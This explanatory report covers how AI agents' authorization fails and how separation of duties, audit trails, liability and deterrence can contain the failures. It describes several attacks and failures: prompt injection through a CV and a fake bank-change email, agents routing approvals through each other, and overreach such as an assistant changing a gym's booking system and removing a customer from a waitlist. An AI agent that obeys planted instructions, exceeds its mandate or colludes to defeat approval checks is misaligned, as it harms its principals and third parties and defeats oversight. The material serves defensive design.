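# When an AI agent's authorization fails: separation of duties, audit trails, liability and deterrence

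## What an authorization failure is and which controls stand outside the agent

An AI agent is a language-model system that takes actions through tools, such as sending a payment, deleting a file or changing a booking, whereas a chatbot only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the language model plans a step, the software around it carries out that step, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next one. This loop lets an agent work through a long task with nobody watching each step.

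An agent's authorization is the permission someone gives it to take certain actions, for certain people and within certain limits. An authorization failure is an action that the responsible person did not permit, whether or not the computer system allowed it.

Organisations faced this problem with employees long before software, and developed safeguards that do not depend on the employee behaving well. Four of them might also suit AI agents: separation of duties (dividing a sensitive task between two parties), audit trails (keeping records that others can check), liability (making someone pay for the harm), and deterrence (threatening a penalty in advance).

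### How an agent comes to hold authority

An agent's authority comes from a credential and an instruction, which usually do not match. Computers check the credential, which may be an API key (a secret string that a service accepts from whoever presents it) or an OAuth token (which gives a program limited access to a person's account without the password). In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out that these limits are coarse. A token may permit "send email" without specifying the recipient, subject or task.

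The principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, gives the instruction in ordinary language. An instruction such as "Triage these tickets" sets a goal and leaves the agent to work out the operations. The agent's mandate, which is what the principal meant to allow, is therefore narrower than what the credential makes possible, and no machine-readable document records the difference. The deployer, who puts the agent to work and grants its permissions, may be a different party from the principal, and the developer who built the agent may be a third.

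Agents also pass authority to one another. In many systems, a lead agent splits a task among sub-agents, which call tools or instruct further agents. Surapani and colleagues describe such a delegation chain, in which the lead agent passes on a summary of the request, the sub-agent sees only its own part, and the tool at the end receives a credential that identifies the software but not the person who made the request. A well-built chain narrows authority at every step, so that an agent told to summarise a file cannot also edit it, but chains often lack this safeguard. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) adds that an agent may accept a message from another agent as an order without checking whether the sender had any right to give it.

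Authorization can fail in a chain of agents even without an attacker. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, describes one agent that reads a dataset, a second that reads another, and a third that combines the results for a user. Even if each retrieval is permitted, the combined answer may reveal something the user has no right to know. Tallam argues that this problem would remain even if nobody could trick an agent.

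### Theft, misdirection and overreach

Authorization fails in three ways, which differ in where the unpermitted decision comes from.

In credential theft, someone else obtains the agent's key or token and uses it directly, whether or not the agent is running. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber agencies from five countries wrote together, organisations create opportunities for theft when they leave keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. The thief then appears to other systems as the trusted agent.

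In misdirection, the agent keeps its credential and uses it for the wrong party. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) distinguishes this from theft: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The usual cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a CV with hidden text telling a recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. A database keeps commands and data apart, so programmers can stop it from treating one as the other, but a language model receives both in a single stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and prefers to call the model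 an "inherently confusable deputy".

The phrase adapts an older term. In computer security a confused deputy is a program with privileges that a less privileged party induces to use them on that party's behalf. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a version with no planted text at all. An employee asks an agent to show everyone's salary. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of user and resource. Then

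(employee, salary database) ∉ R, but (agent, salary database) ∈ R,

and if the agent answers with its own permissions instead of the employee's, the employee has gained access that nobody granted.

Models differ considerably in how easily planted text leads them to attempt unauthorized actions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models in which the 12 cheaper ones attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. These were attempts in a test environment, not actual breaches.

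Overreach occurs when an agent exceeds its mandate while doing its job, and it can happen without a thief or a planted instruction. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a press report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not undo the removal.

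In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement so far of how often agents exceed their instructions. They built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases and ran four models in 24 configurations, for a total of 6,864 runs. For each task, they listed actions that lay outside the instruction but left them technically possible. Agents took at least one of these actions in 19.2% of runs. Letting the models reason for longer made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

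The overall figure of 19.2% mixes misdirection with overreach, because some of the tasks contained planted instructions. It is also not an estimate of how often deployed agents overreach, because the tasks were derived from known failures. Zhang and colleagues compared 87 matched pairs of tasks, in which one version contained a planted instruction and the other an ordinary work pressure. The rate was 17.6% with planted instructions and 23.5% under ordinary pressure. This comparison is more informative and suggests that a perfect defence against attackers would leave much of the problem in place.

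Agents exceed their authorization partly because users rarely list what is off-limits, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes, so an agent has to infer the boundary. Agents could ask, but in *DelegationBench* (2026) models asked less often when acting than their own judgments about the same situations implied they should. An action counts as an authorization failure whatever the agent's motive. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) compare agents with human insiders, whom US government definitions count as a risk whether they do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". Models have engaged in sabotage and deception in laboratory tests, though Pistillo and colleagues caution that such behaviour may not carry over to deployment.

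### An agent that pays invoices

A manufacturer might use an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the accounts inbox, matches each invoice to a purchase order and pays from the firm's bank account. A criminal posing as a regular supplier emails to say that the supplier has changed banks, and gives a new account number. The agent updates the supplier's record and pays the next invoice, for €48,000, into the criminal's account.

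The firm and the sum are invented, but criminals have long used this fraud, known as business email compromise, on human clerks. Mellafe Zuvic tried a version of it on a mock payment agent running two inexpensive models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o mini, and both attempted the unauthorized payment in ten trials out of ten. Both models are well behind the current frontier, so the result is weak evidence of how often a strong agent would fall for it.

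The same manufacturer could lose money in other ways. A thief could copy the agent's banking key and make the payment without the agent. Or, as overdue invoices piled up, the agent could pay one that the purchasing manager had put on hold.

### Why the permission check passes

A typical permission check tests whether the credential is valid, whether this agent may use this tool, and whether the request has the right form. A stolen key passes because the key is genuine. The payment to the criminal passes because the agent is genuine, paying invoices is its job, and the new account number has the right number of digits. The invoice on hold also passes, because the agent uses the payment tool every day and the manager's decision exists only in an email.

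Common software does little to narrow this gap by default. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three widely used agent toolkits, LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can call, but none, as shipped, checks the values in each call, such as the payee or the amount, against a policy before carrying it out. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns of systems that check permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result after circumstances have changed.

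Mellafe Zuvic built a stricter check that compares every proposed payment with a list of approved accounts, and it blocked the fraudulent payout that LangChain's default settings had let through. This would protect the manufacturer as long as the list is right. But suppliers sometimes change banks, and then somebody has to update the list. If the agent is allowed to do that based on an email, the check gives no protection, so Mellafe Zuvic insists that no entry may come from a model's output. The manufacturer still has to decide which people may change a supplier's bank details and who confirms the change.

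Checks of this kind are a form of technical supervision, the software that restricts or watches an agent while it runs. Other forms have limits too. Surapani and colleagues note that filters for malicious text lower the rate of successful injection but do not bring it to zero. A sandbox, which confines an agent to certain files and networks, cannot determine whether a transfer serves the user's purpose, and a monitor that reads the log after execution cannot prevent an irreversible act. Tallam cites an evaluation in which the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, missed 81.0% of violations in deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Tallam also cites a survey of threats to agent tools in which no single defence covered more than 34% of the threats, while a combination covered 91%. Layered technical supervision is worth having, but the six cyber agencies still advise organisations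 to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the invoice agent.

### Four controls outside the agent

External controls work through people, organisations or law. They differ in when they operate and in whose conduct they are meant to change.

| Control | When it operates | Whom it acts on | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties: no single party can both propose and approve a sensitive act | Before the act | The agent, which cannot finish alone; the approver, who has to check | The agent proposes the new bank details; a clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file |
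| Audit trail: a lasting record from which someone else can establish who did what, and on whose authority | Recording during the act, reading afterwards | The deployer, who has to keep and read it; the approver, whose decisions it preserves | The record connects the payment to the changed entry, the email and the clerk |
| Liability: a legal duty to pay for or otherwise answer for harm | After the act | The deployer and the developer | The law settles who bears the €48,000 |
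| Deterrence: preventing an act through the expectation of a penalty | Threat before the act, penalty after it | Anyone who can foresee the penalty: criminal, approver, deployer, developer | The clerk phones because skipping the call could cost the job |

Liability also matters before a loss occurs, because a manufacturer that expects to bear the loss has a reason to require the phone call. It is much less certain whether the prospect of a penalty can change the agent's own behaviour.

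People who build agents give less attention, at least in public, to controls that operate late in the sequence. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Of these, 40 clearly showed how agents reach their tools and 37 clearly showed monitoring records. Only 6 made clear where a person or policy could stop an action, 2 how to recover from a wrong one, and 1 how an affected person could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents for their technical detail, and a control missing from a public document may still exist in practice. They also argue, independently of the counts, that a log is only evidence and that accountability also requires somebody with the standing to question the action and demand a correction.

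The manufacturer can set rules for its own agents, but if its supplier sends invoices through another agent, the manufacturer cannot impose an approval step on that agent or open its logs. Reid and colleagues find that as agents interact across organisations, and then on the open internet, controls depend less on the deployer and more on shared rules and public infrastructure.

Separation of duties and audit trails are organisational rules, but firms mostly carry them out in software, which blurs the line between technical and external controls. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents distinct roles for reading and acting, preventing them from writing to their own logs, and requiring several agents to approve actions of moderate risk, with a human approver as well where the stakes are high. A useful test is whether a safeguard still holds when the agent misbehaves. A log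 that the agent can edit fails this test, and approval by a second agent passes only if an email that fools the first agent does not also fool the second. An unaltered log can still mislead. In one of the Directorate's scenarios, an intruder works through a trusted procurement agent, and the records look legitimate. The guidance also warns that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents.

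Most of the strong evidence on these controls concerns people, and it may not apply to agents. An experiment with human approvers can isolate the effect of a second signature, but its subjects fear dismissal and get tired, and an agent may do neither. Comparisons of firms before and after a change in the law involve real money, though the firms may differ in other respects. Experiments with AI agents test agents directly, but in simulated settings. Records of deployed agents come from real settings but omit whatever nobody logged. A case report proves that a failure can happen but doesn't show how often. A statute shows what the law requires, which may differ from what firms do. Theory predicts what follows if its assumptions hold. Ten case reports do not make up for a missing experiment, so each kind of evidence needs to be weighed separately before combining them to judge a control.

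## How separation of duties and audit trails work in theory

Separation of duties and audit trails both come from bookkeeping. Accountants split the handling of money into four functions: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording what happened, and reconciling the record with the asset. Ideally nobody performs more than one of them. A cashier who also keeps the ledger can take €500 from the till and enter a false refund to cover it. If a colleague keeps the ledger, the cashier needs that colleague's help. If a third person compares the till with the ledger every evening, they need that person's help too. The comparison requires a record of the day's transactions.

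A simple, familiar form of separation of duties is the rule that a cheque needs two signatures. Botha and Eloff (2001) use it as an example of a business rule that a computer system may have to enforce.

### From ledgers to computers

Computer scientists adopted the principle in the 1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called it separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organisations or programs can keep the keys. A single accident, deception or dishonest keyholder is then not enough to open it. Their glossary defines the entity that holds an authorization in a computer system as the "unit of accountability". That definition fits AI agents poorly, because the agent holds the authorization but a person or firm has to answer for its use.

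Early research on computer security mostly served the military, whose main concern was secrecy. In April 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that this work had neglected businesses' need for integrity, meaning records that nobody can falsify or corrupt. Their policy combined separation of duties, an audit trail and "well-formed transactions", according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

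A well-formed transaction changes data only through a vetted program that keeps the books consistent, for instance by debiting one account whenever it credits another. Consistent books can still be false, as when they record a payment to a supplier that does not exist. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), explain that a computer cannot normally check directly whether its records match the world. Organisations check this indirectly, by splitting an operation into parts and having a different person carry out each one.

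Clark and Wilson required the system to enforce separation of duties by keeping a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data, and refusing everything else. An agent's credential is much looser because it usually doesn't specify the payee.

### Static and dynamic separation

Nash and Poland work through a purchasing department that handles each invoice in three steps. Someone enters it, someone verifies that the goods arrived at the agreed price, and someone authorises the payment. Static separation ties each step to a job, so that clerks enter, purchasing officers verify and supervisors authorise. Real offices are rarely so rigid. An idle purchasing officer will help to enter a backlog, and a supervisor may verify a complicated invoice. But nobody verifies an invoice they entered themselves, or authorises one they verified. Dynamic separation enforces just this, by letting a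 person act on an item only if

1. their role permits that type of action, and
2. they have taken no other action on the same item.

The computer therefore has to record who did what to each item. In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) stores this history with the item itself, much as a paper form carries its signatures. Each cheque starts with three steps to be completed: a clerk prepares it, a supervisor approves it and a clerk issues it. If Tom prepares the cheque and Dick approves it, the system blocks Tom from issuing it, even though he is a clerk and may issue other cheques, so another clerk, Harry, has to issue it.

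Static separation can fail even if nobody ever holds two conflicting permissions at once. Suppose Bob has permission to order goods and places an order. An administrator later replaces that permission with one to authorise payments, and Bob authorises the payment for his earlier order. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues add in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC* (role-based access control, which attaches permissions to jobs) that static rules assume one system controls all role assignments. That assumption fails when agents from several firms take part in the same process.

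Dynamic separation can cause problems when few staff are present. At lunchtime, for example, the only supervisor in the office may be the person who entered the invoice. Nash and Poland warn that if the software just blocks the next step, people will borrow each other's passwords. They suggest letting a colleague redo the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, as one person might cross out a signature and another sign instead.

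Sandhu also considers separate but related items, which matters for payment fraud. If Dick created an account, he should not approve cheques for it. By the same logic, whoever changes a supplier's bank details should not approve the next payment to that supplier. Checking each transaction separately would not reveal this conflict.

Separation of duties is now a formal requirement for many organisations. NIST asks organisations to identify and document the duties that need separating, and to set access permissions to match, in control AC-5 of its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). The accompanying guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-5 Separation Of Duties*, says the aim is to reduce the risk of abuse "without collusion". It also recommends that people who administer access permissions should not administer the audit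 function. NIST leaves the choice of duties to the organisation, so a firm can document a division that offers little protection.

### Why the second approver has to be independent

A second approver helps only by catching what the first one missed. How often that happens depends on how good each approver is and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly passes a bad payment with probability p. Let A equal 1 if the first reviewer passes it and 0 otherwise, and define B in the same way for the second reviewer. The product AB equals 1 only when both pass the payment, so the probability that both pass it is the average value of AB. The correlation ρ between A and B is by definition

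ρ = (average of AB − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

Here p² is the value that the average of AB would take if the reviewers were independent, and p(1 − p) is the variance of A and also of B. Rearranging gives

P(both pass) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each of two reviewers passes a bad payment 10% of the time (p = 0.1) and their errors are independent (ρ = 0), both pass it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both pass it 5.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). If they always err together (ρ = 1), both pass it 10% of the time, so the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one misses.

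The formula can be written as p × [ρ + (1 − ρ)p], as if the second reviewer copied the first with probability ρ and otherwise judged the payment independently. If each reviewer misses 10% of bad payments and ρ = 0.5, the second passes 55% of the bad payments that the first missed, so 5.5% of all bad payments get past both. Independence can matter more than skill. Two independent reviewers who each miss 20% of bad payments let only 4% through.

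If the correlation arises from something like copying, adding more reviewers barely helps. Suppose each of k reviewers passes a bad payment with probability p, and that they share a single verdict with probability ρ and otherwise judge separately. The probability that all of them pass a bad payment is then ρp + (1 − ρ)pᵏ. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, a third reviewer lowers this probability from 5.5% to 5.05%, and no number of reviewers will bring it below 5%.

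A drawback of independence is that two reviewers together block more good payments, because their mistakes overlap less. If each wrongly blocks 2% of good payments, two independent reviewers block about 4% between them, while two whose errors correlate at 0.5 block about 3%.

Financial firms tried to make approvers independent of each other well before AI agents. Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a hand-held device for authenticating payment instructions, with several thousand in use. It released an instruction only after two officers, one from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team, had approved it, which made collusion harder. Separate teams protect less against an honest mistake, since both officers may rely on the same forged document.

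### Copies, mutual approval and summaries

Suppose the manufacturer from the invoice example has one agent propose payments and a second copy of the same model approve them. The copies have separate accounts, so the arrangement satisfies a dynamic separation rule. But both copies had the same training, so an email that fools one will probably fool the other. Their errors may not correlate perfectly, because a model's output can vary from run to run and the copies may have different instructions. The manufacturer would have to measure the correlation, because nobody can determine it from the design alone. Measuring it on ordinary errors might underestimate it, because a criminal who tries one email after another until the proposing agent falls for it is, in effect, also searching for an email that works on the approving agent.

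Sandhu addressed a version of this problem in 1990, when programs were starting to make approval decisions. Sandhu wanted to separate duties among the people who write, maintain and install the programs, so that no single programmer could modify all three of the programs that prepare, approve and issue a cheque. Others thought that separate steps no longer served a purpose and that one program could do all three. Two copies of one model do not meet Sandhu's requirement, because one developer made both.

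An approving model from another developer would pass it, but might still read the same forged email. Surapani and colleagues distinguish a delegation graph, which records who passed authority to whom, from a provenance graph, which records where information came from. Two approvers may be unconnected in the delegation graph but depend on the same email in the provenance graph. So a copy of the same model that checks last year's supplier file could be a more independent approver than another developer's model that sees only the email.

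Agents can also approve each other's requests. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) quotes an industry analysis saying that people cannot approve their own requests, whereas agents can "by routing through each other". Agent A might ask agent B to approve a payment and then approve B's next request in return, or a lead agent might start a sub-agent and instruct it to approve. Each payment carries two names, so it passes a rule that compares user names. People would have to collude to do this, which takes some trust and risks exposure. Agents do not need to agree on anything. If B treats A's message as an order, B approves whatever A proposes, and the second approval provides no check. A sound rule would therefore require an approver that the proposer cannot create or instruct, and whose own requests the proposer does not approve.

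Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) point out in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* that dividing roles does not tie an approval to an exact payment. An agent could get independent approval to pay one payee and then send the money to another. Jing tested a design with separate planning, approving, executing and auditing roles that ties each approval to the exact content of the action and lets the agent use each approval only once.

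A human approver does not share the model's particular weaknesses, but may know only what the agent reports. Suppose the agent believes the criminal's email and writes, "Supplier has changed banks, details updated, invoice matches order." The clerk sees nothing wrong because the summary leaves out the unfamiliar sender address. If summaries omit the warning sign half the time, and the clerk misses 10% of bad payments when the sign is visible, the clerk passes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%, of the bad payments the agent proposes. The share is the same for two reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.5. Reading the summaries more carefully will not lower it much. The clerk needs to see the original email or, better, use a source the criminal cannot reach, such as the supplier's phone number from an old contract.

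### What a record has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, work out what an audit trail has to contain by starting from the verdict an auditor has to reach, which they write as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ).

The record has five elements: the action s, its context c, a judgement ν of "comply" or "violate" under a stated policy, the responsible party or chain of parties r, and whatever protects the record from tampering, σ. Each element depends on its own condition, and any one condition can fail while the other four hold.

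| Condition | What it lets an auditor establish | How it could fail for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened | The log lists a call to the payment tool but omits the account number |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context it happened | The log omits that an approver rejected the payment before the agent tried again |
| Policy checkability | Whether it complied with the rules | The log has no field for who confirmed the new bank details |
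| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible | The log names the payment agent but not whoever gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Whether the record is trustworthy | An administrator can edit old entries |

Nian and colleagues measure action recoverability by coverage (the share of relevant actions that appear in the log) and fidelity (the share of necessary fields preserved for each logged action). A log that lists all 1,000 of an agent's payments but none of the payees has full coverage but poor fidelity.

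Lifecycle coverage is harder to assess. If the log contains no approval step, the approval may not have happened, or nobody may have recorded it. Nian and colleagues regard this as an open problem and suggest that agents may need to mark explicitly when each phase begins and ends. Missing phases can change how an agent's conduct is judged. An agent whose payment goes through at the first attempt has behaved differently from one that was refused, reworded the request and tried again, but the final entry may look the same in both cases.

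Policy checkability is the subject of their one formal proposition. Take a policy π that a machine can check, such as "nobody may confirm bank details that they entered themselves". Let F be the set of fields needed to check it, here the person who entered the details and the person who confirmed them. If a field in F is missing from the records of every step that could have supplied it, then

π(L) = ⊥,

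where L is the log and ⊥ means "undecidable". The proof is short. Deciding the policy requires every field in F, and the log as a whole lacks one of them. If the manufacturer's log contains "confirmed: yes" without a name, no auditor can tell from it whether anyone broke the rule, even with a million entries to search.

Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from how they define "required". In practice it is also a little too strict. Suppose a policy demands both an approved payee and a separate approver. If the log shows that the payee was not on the approved list, the payment broke the policy, and the auditor does not need to know who approved it. Missing fields matter most when the auditor wants to show that an action was permitted, because then every part of the rule has to hold. Even so, a firm should write its rules first and then choose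 what to log. The proposition also covers only rules a machine can check, and a rule such as "Do not pay suspicious invoices" needs human judgement however good the log is.

Responsibility for an agent's actions must eventually trace back to a person. Gong and colleagues separate the identifier, which establishes which agent acted, from the named human who remains responsible for the agent's mandate. An auditor needs both the payment receipt and the record of approval because, as they point out, a receipt does not prove that anyone had authority to make the payment, and an approval does not prove that the payment took place.

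### How hash chaining protects a log

Hash chaining makes later changes to a log detectable. It uses a hash function H, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing one digit of the text produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. For the invoice agent the chain would grow like this:

1. The agent reads the email. The logging software writes entry e₁ and computes its fingerprint, h₁ = H(e₁).
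2. The agent changes the supplier's bank details. The software writes e₂ and computes h₂ = H(e₂, h₁), which depends on the new entry and on the previous fingerprint.
3. A clerk approves the change. The software writes e₃ and computes h₃ = H(e₃, h₂).
4. The agent pays the invoice. The software writes e₄ and computes h₄ = H(e₄, h₃).

Suppose the clerk later edits e₃ so that a colleague appears to have approved the change. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a value for h₃ that differs from the stored one. If the clerk controls the whole log, they could also replace h₃ and h₄. To prevent this, someone else has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, or the software has to sign it with a key that the clerk does not have. An outside copy also reveals whether someone has cut entries off the end.

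Nian and colleagues rank logs by four levels of protection: none, append-only (users can add entries but not delete or reorder them), hash-chained and signed. A digital signature lets an outsider verify the log without trusting the system that produced it, but it does not show whether anyone altered the log before it was signed.

An intact chain also does not show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the agent logs "supplier confirmed by phone" and no call took place, the chain preserves a false statement. Nor does it reveal events that were never logged, such as a payment by a thief using a copied key. Gong and colleagues treat completeness as a separate claim that independent people have to test. The natural test is reconciliation, the fourth of the bookkeeper's functions. Someone compares the agent's log with a record that the agent does not keep, such as the bank statement,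 and looks for payments that appear in only one of them.

### Finding bad payments after the money has gone

Software can check every log entry against a rule if the log contains the necessary fields. When the check needs human judgement, firms usually review a sample.

Suppose the agent makes n bad payments and an auditor picks each payment for review with probability q, independently of the others. An auditor who always recognises a bad payment misses any given one with probability 1 − q and misses all of them with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

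1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With 20 bad payments and a 5% sample, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, though on average the auditor finds only one of the 20. With a single bad payment, the chance is just 5%. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to discover a recurring fault, but it will probably miss a single large fraud. To find one, the manufacturer would do better to review every payment that follows a change of bank details.

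Auditors also make mistakes. If the auditor recognises each sampled bad payment half the time, independently, the chance of catching at least one falls to 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. Correlated errors lower the chance further here too. If there is instead a 50% chance that the auditor does not understand this type of fraud and would miss every instance, the chance of catching at least one is half of 64%, or 32%.

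By the time an auditor opens the log, the €48,000 is in the criminal's account, and an audit can reduce the loss in only three ways. The bank may still recover the money, though this becomes less likely as the criminal moves it on. The manufacturer may correct the fault before the next bad payment. Or the prospect of an audit may have deterred someone beforehand, which requires a person who knows about the audit and fears the consequences.

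How much correction helps depends heavily on when it happens. Suppose the 20 bad payments would go out one at a time, the auditor samples 5% of payments and reviews each sampled payment before the next one leaves, and the first discovery stops the rest. The expected number of bad payments is then (1 − 0.95²⁰)/0.05, or about 12.8, so prompt sampling prevents roughly seven of the 20. A 5% sample at the end of the year has the same 64% chance of finding a bad payment but prevents none of them.

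When a firm cannot reverse a payment, even a mediocre approver may be worth more than a careful auditor, because the approver can stop the payment before any money moves. A second reviewer whose errors correlate at 0.5 with the first's still stops 45% of the bad payments that the first one passed.

### The invoice agent under both controls

The criminal's email about new bank details is a case of misdirection. The clerk's phone call to the supplier works well against it, because the criminal would have to both deceive the agent and intercept the call. Under Sandhu's rule for related items, the clerk who confirms the new details should leave the next payment to someone else. Most of the benefit disappears if the clerk only reads the agent's summary, or if a copy of the agent does the confirming. The audit trail does not stop the payment, but it can show which email led to the change and who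 approved it, provided the log has fields for both. It can also help the manufacturer find other suppliers whose details changed in the same way.

A thief who has copied the agent's banking key can bypass any approval step that exists only in the manufacturer's own software. The bank must therefore require the second approval itself, and the approver's key must be kept somewhere the thief has not reached. Storing both keys on the same server gives little more protection than having one. The agent's log contains no trace of the theft, and its hash chain is intact. The manufacturer will discover the payment by reconciling the log with the bank statement. The bank's record lists the agent as the payer, so identifying who sent the request takes further evidence, such as the network address it came from.

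Overreach is the hardest of the three for both controls to catch, at least when the agent pays an invoice that the purchasing manager had put on hold. The invoice and the supplier are real, and the amount matches the order. A second approver who looks at those documents will approve the payment, however independent and careful they are, because they, like the agent, do not know about the hold. The log may record the payment completely and truthfully, but if the manager's decision exists only in an email, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the payment broke the rule "do not pay invoices on hold". The manufacturer has to record the hold somewhere that both the approver and the auditor will look, before the agent pays.

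## How liability and deterrence work in theory

A second approver and a complete log cost money, and a firm has little reason to pay for them if someone else will bear the loss when its agent causes harm. Liability and deterrence can give it one by making harmful conduct expensive for whoever could have prevented it.

### Expected penalties

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats breaking a rule as an economic choice like any other. Someone commits an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and money. Let g be the gain, p the chance of detection and f the cost of the penalty to the offender. For a person who cares only about the average outcome, the offence is worthwhile if

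g > p × f.

A clerk's job is to phone suppliers about new bank details. Skipping a call saves ten minutes, which the clerk values at $5. If an auditor checks 5% of the calls, and a formal warning would be as bad for the clerk as losing $500, the expected penalty for skipping is $25, so the clerk makes the call. The audit trail largely determines the chance of being caught. If nobody records the calls, that chance is close to zero and even a harsh penalty has little effect.

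In this formula, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the penalty. Becker notes that people with judicial experience generally think the chance of detection matters more. They could be right if offenders enjoy risk, because a rare, severe penalty is a bigger gamble than a frequent, mild one.

Penalties also have a practical limit. Deterring a criminal who stands to gain €48,000 from a false invoice, with a 1% chance of detection, would take a penalty worth €4.8 million. Hardly anyone could pay that, and a criminal abroad may face no realistic chance of arrest. In the invoice case, penalties therefore mainly deter the clerk, the managers and the firm.

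### Care under strict liability and negligence

If an agent wrongly pays out the manufacturer's own money, the manufacturer already has a reason to prevent it. Liability matters most when the loss falls on somebody else. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a planted email tricks the agent into sending out the suppliers' account records and a criminal uses them to steal $400,000 from the suppliers. Paying a clerk $4,000 a year to check every file before it leaves the firm would lower that chance to 0.5%.

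The expected loss then falls from $8,000 a year (2% of $400,000) to $2,000. The check saves $6,000 and costs $4,000, so a firm that has to pay for all the harm it causes will buy it.

Courts can make the firm pay under either of two rules. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test of reasonable care in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), an American case about a barge that broke loose and sank. In the algebraic form that Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* reproduces, a party that skips a precaution is negligent if

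B < PL,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. The formula gives the right answer only if P is the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability. For the clerk's check, PL is then 1.5% of $400,000, or $6,000, so the firm is negligent if it refuses to spend $4,000. With the whole 2%, PL would be $8,000, and a court would fault the firm for refusing a $7,000 check that prevented only $6,000 of harm.

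A firm that can pay its debts buys the $4,000 check under both rules, but its decision whether to use the agent can depend on the rule. This comparison goes back to Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose the agent saves the firm $5,000 a year in wages. Using it safely costs $6,000 a year: $4,000 for the clerk and $2,000 for the thefts that still happen. Under strict liability the firm pays both and is better off without the agent. Under negligence it pays only for the clerk and makes $1,000 a year from the agent, while the suppliers lose $2,000 on average. This could matter a great deal for AI agents, because under negligence a firm that runs each copy with reasonable care can run thousands of copies without paying for the thefts that still happen.

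Under strict liability, courts also don't have to decide what reasonable care means for a technology that changes every few months. But American courts use it sparingly. They generally require an activity to be uncommon as well as dangerous, as *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) explains. Shavell thinks they should drop the requirement that it be uncommon. If they keep it, AI agents will become harder to bring under strict liability as more firms use them.

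### Untraced losses and firms that cannot pay

A firm has less reason to prevent harm if it expects to pay for only part of it. Suppose investigators trace only half of such thefts to the manufacturer. The clerk's check then saves the firm $3,000 a year instead of $6,000, so the firm does not spend the $4,000 on it.

Now suppose investigators trace every theft, but the manufacturer has only $200,000. It is judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay all the damages it would owe. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that such a firm treats any liability larger than its assets as if it were equal to them. The check would save the manufacturer 1.5% of $200,000, which is again $3,000, so it still does not buy the check.

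Doubling the damages helps when some losses go untraced, but not when a firm has too little money to pay. If a court awards $800,000 for each traced theft and investigators trace half of them, a firm that can pay in full loses $400,000 per theft on average, so it buys the check. The firm with only $200,000 in assets loses $200,000 whether the court awards $400,000 or $800,000, so its decision stays the same.

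One expression covers both problems. Let x be the firm's spending on care, p(x) the chance of harm given that spending, h the harm, y the firm's assets, t the share of cases that investigators trace to the firm, and m the multiple of the harm that courts award. The firm chooses x to minimise

x + t × p(x) × min(y, mh).

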